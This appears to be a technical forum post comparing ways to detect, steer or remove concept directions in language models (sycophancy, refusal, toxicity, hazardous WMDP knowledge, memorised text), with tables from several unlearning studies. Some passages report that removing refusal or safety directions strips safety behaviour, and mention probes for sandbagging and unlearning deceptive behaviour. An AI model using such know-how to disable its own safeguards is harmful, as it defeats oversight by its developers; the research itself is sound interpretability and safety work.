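A forum post from 2026, by one independent author, compares three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering against it and projecting it out. It covers sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal in four model families, with directions from the difference of means, δ, and from logistic regression. Steering worked in every combination. Projecting out did not, and the two kinds of direction failed in different places. The post lists these results:

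| Model and behaviour | Projecting out δ | Projecting out the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduces it | No clear effect |
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raises it by 3 points | Reduces it |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails | Fails at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The author attributes the failures of δ, the difference of means, to a nuisance feature that correlates with the label. For example, if sycophantic examples also tend to be more formal, δ combines sycophancy with formality. If formality is the larger part, projecting out δ removes mostly formality.

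In two dimensions, let the first coordinate be the concept that the model uses and the second be formality, a nuisance feature, and let δ = (1, 4). A new prompt with the concept but neutral formality has the activation (1, 0). Projecting out δ turns this into (0.94, −0.24), so the concept coordinate keeps 94% of its value. On the examples used to compute δ, however, the projection makes the two class means equal in both coordinates. Under this explanation, the behaviour can survive only where the concept and the nuisance feature don't vary together as they did in those examples, which may happen in new prompts or in the text that the model generates.

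The author's check, called whitening, projects out the direction along which activations vary most within each class, then recomputes the difference of means. In the example, if formality causes most of the variation within classes, the recomputed direction is (1, 0), and its cosine similarity with the original δ is only 0.24. A low similarity suggests that δ consists largely of something that also varies within the classes.

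For sycophancy in Llama-3, the similarity was 1.00, so whitening changed nothing, and δ already worked. For Gemma-2 it was 0.54, and removing the whitened direction instead of δ changed the 3-point rise in refusal to a 17-point fall; for Mistral-7B it was 0.12. The author recommends projecting out δ when the similarity is at least 0.80 and the whitened direction otherwise, then checking that a 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero. Across 22 combinations of model, behaviour and checkpoint, this procedure found a working direction in 17 and flagged the other 5.

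The threshold came from the same data, so those counts overstate how well the check would do on a new model. The nuisance feature also doesn't explain why the probe direction failed on sycophancy in Llama-3, where the check found nothing wrong. The probe may have tilted towards directions in which the activations hardly vary, in which case projecting it out would have changed very little. Comparing the variance along ŵ with the variance along random directions, as Jiang does, would test this.

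### Probes pick up correlated features

A logistic regression probe can use a feature that is only correlated with the concept when that feature improves its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use such a feature even when the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy.

Their proof concerns the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this classifier when the classes are perfectly separable. If a clean probe, which uses only the concept, is turned by a small angle ε towards another feature, each example's distance from the boundary changes, to first order, by ε times its value on that feature, counted as positive when the feature points to the correct class. If the feature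 points to the correct class for all the examples nearest the boundary, they all move further away. The other examples start further from the boundary, so a small enough turn keeps them outside the original margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, and training leads to a tilted probe rather than the clean one.

Removing a probe's direction can damage the model's main task, as an example with four points shows. Suppose the first coordinate is the concept and the second is a feature that the model needs for its main task. The examples with the concept are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe on the first coordinate alone classifies all four with a margin of 1, but one along (0.71, 0.71) has a margin of 1.41. Projecting out the (0.71, 0.71) direction moves both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so a task classifier that reads only the second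 coordinate can no longer tell them apart. That classifier ignored the concept before the projection, but its input is now half the task feature minus half the concept.

The difference of means in this example is (4, 0), which points exactly along the concept because the task feature cancels in the averages. That feature matches the concept's label for one example in each class but not for the other. The probe tilts because of the two examples nearest the boundary.

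Kumar and colleagues tested the effect with models they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. One model judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Repeated projection eventually reduced that model's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's training data. Stopping early did not always help. In a synthetic task with a correlation of 0.8, by the time the model's accuracy started to drop, changing the concept shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the edit.

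This weakens amnesic probing, which treats a drop in performance as evidence that the model used the property. The drop may come from removing a correlated feature that the model needs, and removing random directions doesn't control for that. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this with a second control, in which they gave the correct labels back to the word predictor as extra input and fine-tuned it. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech, so the projection had probably destroyed little else, but to only 73.8% for grammatical relations. Fine-tuning can itself add 3 or 4 points, but this doesn't change the comparison. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the model used parts of speech, but not that it used grammatical relations.

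Jiang's refit results create the opposite problem, since a model can keep its performance because the edit left most of the information in place.

Recent work suggests that many safety probes rely on particular words. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words cut the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10. Chance is 0.5, so the probes then ranked most pairs of requests the wrong way round. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports smaller drops of 8 to 38 points for probes of sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) after filtering out text that revealed the behaviour. If a probe relies on keywords, removing its direction would suppress the model's response to those words, and a rephrased request might avoid the effect.

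Probes can also easily reach perfect accuracy when the activations have many more dimensions than there are examples. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained probes for politically sensitive questions that reached 100% accuracy, but so did a control probe that separated food from technology. The paper recommends looking at how a model fails after the removal, since that reveals what the direction encodes. In Qwen3-8B, removing a direction for safety refusals also removed political censorship, although the directions for the two were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity of about 0.05). In DeepSeek and Phi models, the two behaviours were independent. The angle between two directions therefore doesn't reliably predict whether removing one will affect the behaviour linked to the other.

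### Two edits that did reduce toxicity

Neither of the two best-known successes, both from 2024, projects out a direction. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 Medium with about 560,000 labelled online comments, reaching 94% accuracy. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's weight vector from the last layer's activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

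Subtracting the direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, rose from 21.7 to 23.56. The overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones stayed at 0.193. Fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, with a perplexity of 23.34. The researchers had chosen the strength of the subtraction to give a perplexity close to DPO's, so the two results are comparable.

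The edit succeeded partly because it was applied after the last layer, where the model scores each possible next word by the inner product of the activation and that word's embedding. Ignoring a final normalisation, subtracting cw lowers a word's score by c times the inner product of w and the word's embedding. The words most aligned with this probe were obscenities, so the edit worked much like a fixed penalty on swearing. It changed what the model wrote without removing anything the model had learned about toxic language.

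In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a toxicity probe to change the weights of LLaMA2-7B once, without gradient training. Each neuron in this model's feed-forward blocks has a row of gate weights, and the inner product of that row with the incoming activation x determines how strongly the neuron activates. The researchers added αw, a multiple of the probe's weight vector w, to the 16,384 rows, out of 352,256, that pointed most nearly opposite to w. This changes the input to each edited gate by α(wᵀx). Neurons that were usually inactive became active on toxic text, but little changed on mathematics problems, whose activations were almost perpendicular to w.

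| Edit to LLaMA2-7B | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 79.1 | 41.7 |
| Probe added to the selected rows | 5.17 | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| Random vector added to the selected rows | 41.2 | 76.9 | 40.6 |
| Probe added to random rows | 15.0 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| Probe subtracted from the last layer | 15.9 | 53.5 | 33.7 |

The random vector had little effect, so the probe's direction mattered. Adding the probe to random rows achieved most of the reduction on RealToxicityPrompts but almost none on ToxiGen, so the choice of rows mattered more on ToxiGen. The approach of Lee and colleagues, applied to this larger model in the last row of the table, lowered its MMLU score by 8 points, about half of the model's margin over guessing. The weight edit left MMLU unchanged, although the average over four ability tests fell from 35.9 to 34.9.

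The same method also changed the model's tone. The share of neutral or positive replies to negative messages rose from 36.4% to 54.8%, while average ability fell by 1.9 points. Reversing the aim made the replies more negative.

The neurons that Model Surgery edits respond to toxicity only because the activations still contain a component along the probe direction w. Projecting that component out would switch the new response off. The paper's results are good evidence that a probe direction can help control behaviour, but they do not show that removing that direction makes a model forget.

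### Are dispositions easier to remove than facts?

Taken at face value, the results fit the hypothesis that one direction can control a disposition such as tone, toxicity or sycophancy, but not a body of stored facts. This is plausible because one number per token is enough to represent a tone, which is a single choice that affects a whole answer, but not the thousands of separate answers in WMDP. Removing one direction could therefore affect all those answers only through something they share, such as the model's recognition of the topic.

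However, the comparison behind the hypothesis is uneven. The largest changes in disposition came from steering and Model Surgery, whose strength the researcher can set, while the test on memorised text used projection, which can remove only the component already present. The contrast is much weaker when only projection results are compared. Projecting out δ reduced sycophancy in Llama-3, but projecting out the logistic regression direction did not, and projecting out the truth direction flipped fewer than a fifth of statements.

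Changing a single direction can sometimes affect facts too. When Emneby and colleagues swapped two people's components along the direction of a heavily penalised birth-year probe, Llama-2-7B's predictions of a person's decade of birth moved towards the other person's. A birth year is a stored fact, but it lies on a scale that one direction can represent. Whether a single direction is enough may therefore depend on whether a property has one degree of freedom or many, rather than on whether it is a disposition or a fact.

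Some dispositions may also have no separate direction to remove. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al.) found that, in five Llama and Qwen models, the subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activate overlapping representations. If safety overlaps this much with general ability, removing a direction for safety would damage both.

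A fair test would compare a disposition and a fact in the same model, each with a yes-or-no label, by projecting out directions with similar variance at the same layers. It would also need the refit test to confirm that both removals worked equally well. None of these studies made that comparison, so the hypothesis remains a reasonable guess about where removing a single direction is worth trying.

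## What happens when the model is trained to lose the probe direction?

Fine-tuning against a probe direction can change a model far more than projecting the direction out does. In 2026 three groups used probe directions in a training loss, and their models recited less memorised text, wrote less toxic text or scored lower on WMDP. It is hard to tell how much of this the probe direction itself caused, because training with a meaningless direction can also make a model forget.

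### RMU, the baseline with a random direction

RMU, from the conference version of Li and colleagues' work on WMDP, uses no probe. It fine-tunes a model so that its activations on forget text move to one arbitrary point, while its activations on retain text stay where they were. The loss is

L = E_F‖h − cu‖² + α E_R‖h − h₀‖²

where h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation of a frozen copy of the original model on the same text, and E_F and E_R are averages over the forget and retain sets. The vector u has length one and random coordinates, c sets how far from zero the target lies, and α sets how strongly training protects the retain text.

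Dang and colleagues applied this loss at the seventh layer and updated only the feed-forward output matrices of layers five to seven. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the average score on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to guessing. The MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 55.3%.

The random vector u has to stay the same throughout training. Dang and colleagues tested this with a variant that trains the activation h toward h₀ + cu, where h₀ is the original activation and c is a constant. With one fixed u, the WMDP score fell to 26.5%, but with a new u at every step it fell only to 53.1%. If the random vectors have unit length and average to zero, the expected squared distance between h and the changing target is ‖h − h₀‖² + c², which is smallest when the activation stays at h₀.

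RMU works better on some models than others. Atil and colleagues score unlearning by multiplying forgetting by retained knowledge. They rescale both measures so that chance accuracy on MMLU gives a score of zero and chance accuracy on WMDP counts as complete forgetting. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B but left it at 0.29 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.30 on Qwen2.5-7B. A similar loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, so they designed a separate loss for toxicity.

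### A squared penalty at nine layers

For toxicity, Atil and colleagues train a logistic regression probe at each chosen layer i and then fine-tune the model to minimise

L_F = E_toxic Σᵢ (wᵢᵀhᵢ)²

plus α times a retain loss. Here wᵢ is the probe's weight vector and hᵢ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text. The gradient with respect to hᵢ is 2(wᵢᵀhᵢ)wᵢ, so the push is strongest on activations with a large component along the probe direction and disappears once that component is zero. The retain loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the new and the original activations on Wikipedia text, which preserves their directions but not their lengths.

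They penalise nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network, because the probe directions differ so much between layers that a single shared direction would miss most of the signal in other layers. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity stayed near its original level when they trained against one or two layers, and fell further on average with three or more. The choice of layers mattered almost as much as the number, and groups with middle and late layers tended to do best.

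The forget set was toxic sentences from the ParaDetox dataset. The probes came from TRuST, a dataset with human toxicity labels, and so did the classifier that scored the models' continuations of difficult prompts. Toxicity fell by 6–24%, depending on the model. The combined score here is one minus toxicity, multiplied by the rescaled MMLU accuracy:

| Model | Unedited | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Nine-layer penalty |
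|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Adaptive RMU scales c to the length of the forget activations. The nine-layer penalty scored highest on every model, but only Llama improved by more than 0.03. Mistral had one of the largest improvements in toxicity, but its combined score rose by only 0.02, which means that lost general knowledge cancelled much of the gain. The experiments compare the penalty with versions of RMU but not with the same penalty along random directions, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

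The loss fell at all depths in Mistral, but it rose in the early layers of Llama and rose sharply in the late layers of Olmo. In some late layers of Qwen it went above 80. A squared product of 80 means wᵢᵀhᵢ has a magnitude of about 9, large enough to leave a typical probe almost certain of its answer. Atil and colleagues suggest that Qwen's activations are hard to make orthogonal to the toxicity direction. Activation size may also contribute, because residual-stream activations usually grow with depth and the loss doesn't correct for their length. Qwen's toxicity fell anyway, so the change in behaviour didn't depend on removing the direction from every layer.

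The balance between forgetting and retaining, set by the retain-loss weight α, also varied greatly between models. A reinforcement-learning rule adjusts α during training to lower the total loss, and α ended at 78 for Mistral, 43 for Llama, 5.7 for Qwen and 0.41 for Olmo. Because the retain loss can't be negative, the rule can lower the total loss just by reducing α, which weakens the protection of retain text without improving the model.

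Another difficulty is that the penalty applies only to toxic text. In the two-dimensional example, the prompt with the concept had a component of 2 along ŵ and the prompt without it had 0.2. If training reduces the first component to zero and the retain loss holds the second at 0.2, the two prompts still differ by 0.2, down from 1.8, and the prompt without the concept now has the larger component.

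### Ablation as a training target

Dang and colleagues keep RMU's structure but replace its random point with an edited copy of the original activation. They call the method representational ablation, and its loss is

L = α_F E_F‖h − (h₀ − c(ŵᵀh₀)ŵ)‖² + α_R E_R‖h − h₀‖².

The forget set is WMDP's biology and cybersecurity text, while ŵ comes from a probe for something else, such as truthfulness. A companion method, representational addition, uses the target h₀ + cŵ. The truthfulness probe had a validation accuracy of 71%. The table gives percent accuracy, using the version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question.

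| Model and target | TruthfulQA | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unedited | 39.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Ablate truth vector | 26.1 | 32.9 | 52.0 |
| Ablate random vector | 38.6 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| Add truth vector | 44.9 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Add random vector | 38.4 | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 28.2 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Ablate truth vector | 24.1 | 29.7 | 50.2 |
| Ablate random vector | 28.4 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
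| Add truth vector | 34.1 | 25.0 | 53.0 |
| Add random vector | 28.6 | 25.5 | 53.6 |

Ablating the truth vector made both models less truthful and removed most of their measured hazardous knowledge. Adding it made them more truthful, removed more hazardous knowledge and preserved more general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The retain weight was 1,200 for addition and 20 for ablation, so the difference in MMLU scores may not come only from whether the vector was added or ablated.

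Ablating a random vector had little effect on WMDP, but adding one worked about as well as adding the truth vector. The likely reason is that the two methods move the target by different amounts. Addition moves every target by c, whichever vector is used, but ablation moves it by c|ŵᵀh₀|, which depends on the activation's component along the vector. In 4,096 dimensions, that component is typically 1/64 of the activation's length for a random direction. Ablating a random direction therefore moves the target by about 0.8 of the activation's length with c = 50, the value for the truth vector on Zephyr, and by about 1.9 with c = 120.

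The results for random vectors fit this explanation. Ablating a random vector on Zephyr left WMDP at 50.2%, 47.9% and 37.7% in three runs, which correspond to c = 50, 68 and 120 if each run used the same c as the concept run beside it. The low WMDP score after ablating the truth vector is therefore weak evidence that truthfulness is related to hazardous knowledge. The choice of concept mainly determines the side effect. For example, adding a vector from a probe that recognised requests for capital cities lowered Zephyr's WMDP score to 27.4% and raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 69.0% at naming capitals without being asked to.

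A coefficient of 50 also makes "ablation" a misleading name. Removing the direction completely would use c = 1. With c = 50, a component a becomes −49a, so the target contains much more of the direction than the original did, with the opposite sign. If a model reached this target exactly, one could calculate the original activations from its activations, because multiplying by I − cŵŵᵀ is reversible for every c except 1. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may mask knowledge instead of erasing it.

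The sentiment experiments used a coefficient of 110 or 120 and tested the models on sentences from film reviews. Ablating the sentiment vector in Zephyr lowered its accuracy on positive sentences from 91.6% to 66.6%, and its scores fell to 35.4% on WMDP and 49.5% on MMLU. Ablating a random vector left accuracy on positive sentences at 91.9%, but WMDP still fell almost as far, to 37.7%, while MMLU fell only to 53.8%. In Mistral, ablating the sentiment vector lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 89.8% to 39.8%, WMDP to 31.0% and MMLU to 45.6%.

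The paper presents this as a shift towards negative sentiment and reports that ablating the opposite vector shifts the models towards positive sentiment. But both vectors give the same training target, because ŵ appears twice in the ablation formula, so its sign cancels, and the runs used the same coefficient and retain weight. Both results fit a model that has become worse at telling positive from negative, which is what removing a sentiment direction should do. The result for language was clearer. When asked to continue a text in French, Zephyr used French in 99% of its answers before ablation of a French vector and 26% afterwards.

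The same operation could also strip safety behaviour from a model, a risk the paper recognises.

### Probe-geometry alignment

Rupa and Andy penalise the difference between memorised and ordinary text, which avoids the problem of driving only one class to zero. Each memorised passage pᵢ has a paraphrase qᵢ in the same style that the model doesn't know. Their loss is

L = λ_c CE + (λ/(N|A|)) Σ_d Σᵢ (ŵ_dᵀ[h_d(pᵢ) − h_d(qᵢ)])²

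where CE is the ordinary next-token loss on clean text, N is the number of pairs, A is the set of depths and ŵ_d is the probe direction at depth d. The activations come from the last token of each passage's opening. The penalty restricts one number per depth for each pair and leaves the rest of the activation free.

The direction changes as the model trains, so the researchers refit the probe every 25 steps. On Pythia-70M, they penalised all six layers and trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. They compared the result with four published methods: gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the text to be forgotten; negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more controlled version of gradient ascent; IDK, which trains the model to answer "I don't know"; and RMU.

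| Method | Recall suppressed (nats per token) | Perplexity on other text | Capability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 191.1 | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,198.5 | 1.9% |
| NPO | 18.99 | 491.1 | 38.9% |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285.3 | 67.0% |
| IDK | 1.05 | 240.6 | 79.4% |
| Probe-geometry alignment | 3.25 | 215.5 | 88.6% |

"Capability kept" is the original perplexity divided by the new one. A drop of 3.25 nats multiplies a token's probability by about 0.04. If tokens in the MIT licence fell by that average amount, their typical probability would go from 54% to about 2%. Alignment suppressed more recall than IDK and damaged the model less. Gradient ascent and NPO suppressed much more recall but damaged the model badly, and stopping them earlier might have given a better balance.

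To test whether the probe direction explains the efficiency, Rupa and Andy replaced the penalty with one on the squared length of the whole difference between the activations, keeping the rest of the recipe. They tried four penalty weights:

| Penalty | Recall suppressed (nats) | Cost on other text (nats) | Suppressed per nat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, λ = 1 | 3.25 | 0.055 | 59.4 |
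| Whole activation, λ = 0.001 | 4.27 | 6.107 | 0.70 |
| Whole activation, λ = 0.01 | 5.58 | 4.665 | 1.20 |
| Whole activation, λ = 0.1 | 4.76 | 0.532 | 8.96 |
| Whole activation, λ = 1 | 5.44 | 1.781 | 3.05 |

The probe penalty suppressed 6.6 times as much recall per nat of damage as the best whole-activation penalty, but it suppressed less recall overall than any whole-activation penalty. A weaker edit may get more suppression per nat simply because it stops before further suppression becomes more damaging. The ratio also depends on the text used to measure the damage. On another held-out set, the probe penalty did 0.121 nats of damage, which lowers its suppression per nat to 26.9.

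Applying the probe penalty to activations averaged over all tokens allows a closer comparison, because it suppressed 4.84 nats, almost the same as the 4.76 suppressed by the best whole-activation penalty. It increased held-out loss by 0.324 nats more than the last-token version did. This variant therefore suppressed about 11 to 13 nats per nat of added held-out loss, depending on the held-out set used, compared with 8.96 for the whole-activation penalty. The probe penalty still has an advantage at nearly equal suppression, but a much smaller one than the headline figure indicates.

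The result was weaker on the larger model, Mistral-7B. Alignment at five depths with five pairs of passages suppressed recall by 2.63 nats and raised the loss on other text by 0.72 nats, a ratio of 3.6. Perplexity on other text therefore roughly doubled, even though Rupa and Andy had raised the weight on the ordinary next-token loss from 1 to 3 for stronger protection. They also refitted the probe every 10 steps in this run. They compared alignment with other methods only on Pythia-70M, so it is unclear whether it still beats them at this scale.

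The residual stream may also be the wrong place to apply the penalty if the only goal is to stop recitation. Rupa and Andy studied a small character-level model trained to recall nine secrets. They used causal tracing, which measures how much restoring one component's activity restores an answer, to find the three attention heads, out of 32, that contributed most to recall. Applying the alignment penalty only to those heads' outputs cut the probability of recall from 0.98 to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and lowered perplexity from 1.403 to 1.380. With the same λ, penalising the whole residual stream along the probe direction cut the probability of recall to 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ and raised perplexity to 1.420.

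### Why does training suppress recall when projection did not?

On Pythia-70M, projecting out a probe direction at the fourth layer lowered the log-probability of memorised text by at most 0.116 nats per token, while alignment lowered it by 3.25 nats on average. Training was not the only difference between the two edits. Projection removed one direction at one depth, and later layers rebuilt part of the signal. Alignment covered six depths and refitted the direction about eight times during the run, so it penalised up to 48 different directions.

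The number of directions removed could explain some of the difference. In the character-level model, Rupa and Andy first used MEMIT, which rewrites the weights that store an association, and then projected out probe directions at every depth. With MEMIT alone, the probability of recall was 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. Removing ten directions per depth lowered it to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, and perplexity rose from 1.90 to 2.09. But removing five raised it to 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, higher than with MEMIT alone, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with the number of directions.

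Training to lower an activation's component along the probe direction ŵ can also move the activation in other directions. Suppose an activation h depends on an earlier activation x through a matrix J, so that h = Jx. A gradient step that lowers ŵᵀh moves x along −Jᵀŵ, which moves h along −JJᵀŵ. This is parallel to ŵ only in special cases. For example, let ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), and let J double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged. Then JJᵀŵ = (2.4, 0.8), and lowering the component along ŵ by 1 moves the activation by (−1.15, −0.38). This movement has a component of length 0.69 perpendicular to ŵ, whereas projection would move the activation only along ŵ. If later layers use the perpendicular part to produce the memorised words, training can disrupt recall even if the probe direction has no direct role in it.

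*InstantForget* (2026), which concerns backdoors in classifiers, gives a condition that explains why projection often falls short. A classifier's last layer scores each class k by an inner product vₖᵀh and predicts the class with the highest score. Projecting out a direction q reduces the lead of class t over class j by

(qᵀh)(qᵀ(v_t − v_j)).

Projecting out a direction changes a classifier's prediction only if it reduces the top class's lead over some other class by more than the size of that lead. The same is true of a language model's choice of the next word, ignoring the final normalisation. A model that recites a text gives many of the right words a large lead. One projection can remove only a fixed amount of that lead, but training can keep changing the activation as long as doing so lowers the loss.

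*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* shows how far such changes can go.

In this 2026 paper, unlearning with a different kind of loss reversed the average component of the activations along the original mean-difference direction in the reasoning model QwQ. At layer 56, it went from +176 to −171, whereas projection would have set it to zero. A probe could still separate the two kinds of prompt with 93–99% accuracy. New probes could often separate the classes after Rupa and Andy's alignment too.

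None of this shows that alignment works because of the probe direction. The whole-activation penalty also suppressed recall, and Rupa and Andy didn't test a penalty along random directions with the same schedule. If random directions worked equally well, the benefit would come from using a narrow penalty on matched pairs of texts, and the probe would be unnecessary.

### Would a mean-difference direction work as well?

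Neither Atil and colleagues nor Rupa and Andy tried the difference of means, δ, in their losses. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (Pathak and Das, 2026) uses something close to it for image and audio classifiers. Pathak and Das smooth each activation from the class to be forgotten with its nearest neighbours, average the results, and fine-tune the last few layers with a penalty on the squared component along that average. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to nearly zero. They add the fine-tuning because projection at inference only blocks the output and leaves the parameters unchanged. Unlike δ, an average activation includes whatever the classes have in common. The method assumes that the other classes have almost no component along the forgotten class's average, which requires the classes' averages to be nearly at right angles.

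Dang and colleagues directly compared the logistic regression weights with three replacements on Zephyr-7B, using truthfulness as the concept. The replacements were δ, the weights of a ridge regression probe, and a direction from K-means, which groups activations without using labels.

| Vector | TruthfulQA, ablated | WMDP, ablated | MMLU, ablated | WMDP, added | MMLU, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
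| Logistic regression | 26.1 | 32.9 | 52.0 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Difference of means | 31.1 | 27.7 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 54.6 |
| Ridge regression | 31.7 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| K-means | 27.8 | 29.0 | 45.3 | 26.2 | 55.7 |

Ablating δ removed more hazardous knowledge than ablating the logistic regression direction, but it lowered MMLU by 5 more points. The logistic regression direction had the larger effect on truthfulness, the concept it was trained to detect. The steering experiments on Gemma would suggest the opposite, although they tested adding a concept at inference.

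The differences in WMDP don't follow the probes' validation accuracy. K-means reached only 56%, yet ablating its direction left WMDP at 29.0%. Some of the variation is probably noise. A logistic regression probe trained on 90% of the data had the same validation accuracy as the one in the table, but ablating its direction left WMDP at 36.6% instead of 32.9%.

Much of the remaining difference may come from how far the activations are moved. If forget activations have a larger component along δ than along the probe direction, the same coefficient moves them further along δ, which would lower both WMDP and MMLU. Adding a unit vector moves the target the same distance whichever vector is used, and with addition the four WMDP scores were within 4 points of one another.

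## When does the edit preserve general capability?

An edit can preserve general capability because it barely changes the activations of retained text, or because later layers barely use the edited direction. In the second case, the edit also has little effect on the model's outputs for the forget set. The model scores equally well on a general benchmark in both cases.

### How far the edit moves retained text

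Projecting out ŵ moves an activation h by a distance of |ŵᵀh|. On retained text, the mean squared change is therefore

E_R(ŵᵀh)² = Var_R(ŵᵀh) + (ŵᵀμ_R)²

where μ_R is the average activation on that text. The variance term is unavoidable, because making the component constant means losing its variation. The squared mean disappears if the edit sets the component to its retained average instead of zero. For example, if the component averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, setting it to zero gives a mean squared change of 26, and setting it to 5 gives 1. For several perpendicular directions, the changes add up. Steering by −cŵ always gives c², whatever the text.

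Removing a probe direction often disturbs retained text little by this measure, because the probe puts more weight on axes with little noise. Suppose δ has equal components along two axes whose variances within each class are 1 and 0.01. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, 100), and the variance along ŵ is 0.010, compared with 0.505 along δ. If retained text has the same variances, projecting out ŵ while keeping the average disturbs it about one-fiftieth as much as projecting out δ. But the component along ŵ varies just as little within the forget text, so the edit also removes little there, as in the earlier comparison with LEACE.

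### Precise edits and idle directions

The damage also depends on what later layers do with the component. Since projecting out ŵ changes a linear readout βᵀh by −(ŵᵀh)(ŵᵀβ), the readout's mean squared change on retained text is

(ŵᵀβ)² E_R(ŵᵀh)².

For a small edit to a real network, the gradient of the output with respect to h replaces β. The table gives typical sizes for each quantity in four invented cases.

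| Direction | Component, forget text | Component, retained text | Sensitivity ŵᵀβ | Readout change, forget text | Readout change, retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Idle | 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Nearly empty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shared | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Removing a direction would hardly change the MMLU score if the direction matters only for the forget topic, if the model doesn't use it, or if activations have almost no component along it. Only the effect on forget text distinguishes the first case from the other two, so a capability score means little without a forgetting score from the same edited model at the same edit strength.

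A random-direction control helps if it moves the activations as far as the probe edit does. Projecting out a random unit vector u usually moves them less, because activations can have tens of times more variance along a probe direction. Subtracting (ŵᵀh)u instead moves each activation h exactly as far as projecting out ŵ does. If the probe edit harms performance on forget text more than this control does, and harms performance on retained text no more, the direction itself matters. If neither edit harms performance on either kind of text, the model can tolerate a change of that size.

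### Removing one or four probe directions

Rupa and Andy measured how removing probe directions at inference affects the general capability of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. They removed either one direction at each of the last two layers or four at each of the last three, and ran five multiple-choice tests without worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points.

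| Test | Guessing | Unedited | One direction | Four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 26.62 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| PIQA | 50 | 59.79 | −1.14 | −1.14 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 51.56 | −2.17 | +2.87 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 36.83 | −0.51 | −1.30 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 51.93 | +1.26 | +0.63 |
| Mean change | | | −0.52 | +0.19 |

No score moved by more than 2.9 points, and the average barely changed. But the unedited model is within two points of guessing on HellaSwag, BoolQ and WinoGrande, so it has almost no ability to lose on those tests. On PIQA and ARC-Easy, it scores about 10 and 12 points above guessing. Removing four directions reduced each of those margins by roughly 11%, or about one point, which could easily be noise. Testing a larger model with more ability would be more informative.

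The same model also kept reciting memorised text after a similar projection at one layer. These small benchmark changes could therefore be explained at least as well by the model not using the removed direction as by the edit being precise. They do show that removing a few directions need not severely damage a model, unlike removing hundreds of dimensions by iterative nullspace projection.

### Making the direction perpendicular to the retained average

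Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, describe a method called GUARD-IT that steers away from the forget set without training. It groups the forget documents into clusters by topic and averages the activations in each cluster. If p is the average for the clusters that match a prompt and r is the average activation on retained text, the direction is

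v = p − sr, with s = pᵀr/‖r‖².

This makes v perpendicular to r. The method scales v to the typical length of an activation, subtracts a fraction α of the scaled vector from the activation, and rescales the result to the activation's original length.

The ordinary mean difference is p − r, which equals v + (s − 1)r. It matches the perpendicular direction v when s = 1, meaning that forget and retained text have the same average component along r. Otherwise, steering with the mean difference also moves activations along r, which represents what retained texts have in common. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, both directions gave nearly the same forgetting and utility. On the 1B and 3B Llama models, the perpendicular direction could be applied at higher strengths than the mean difference before the answers became less fluent.

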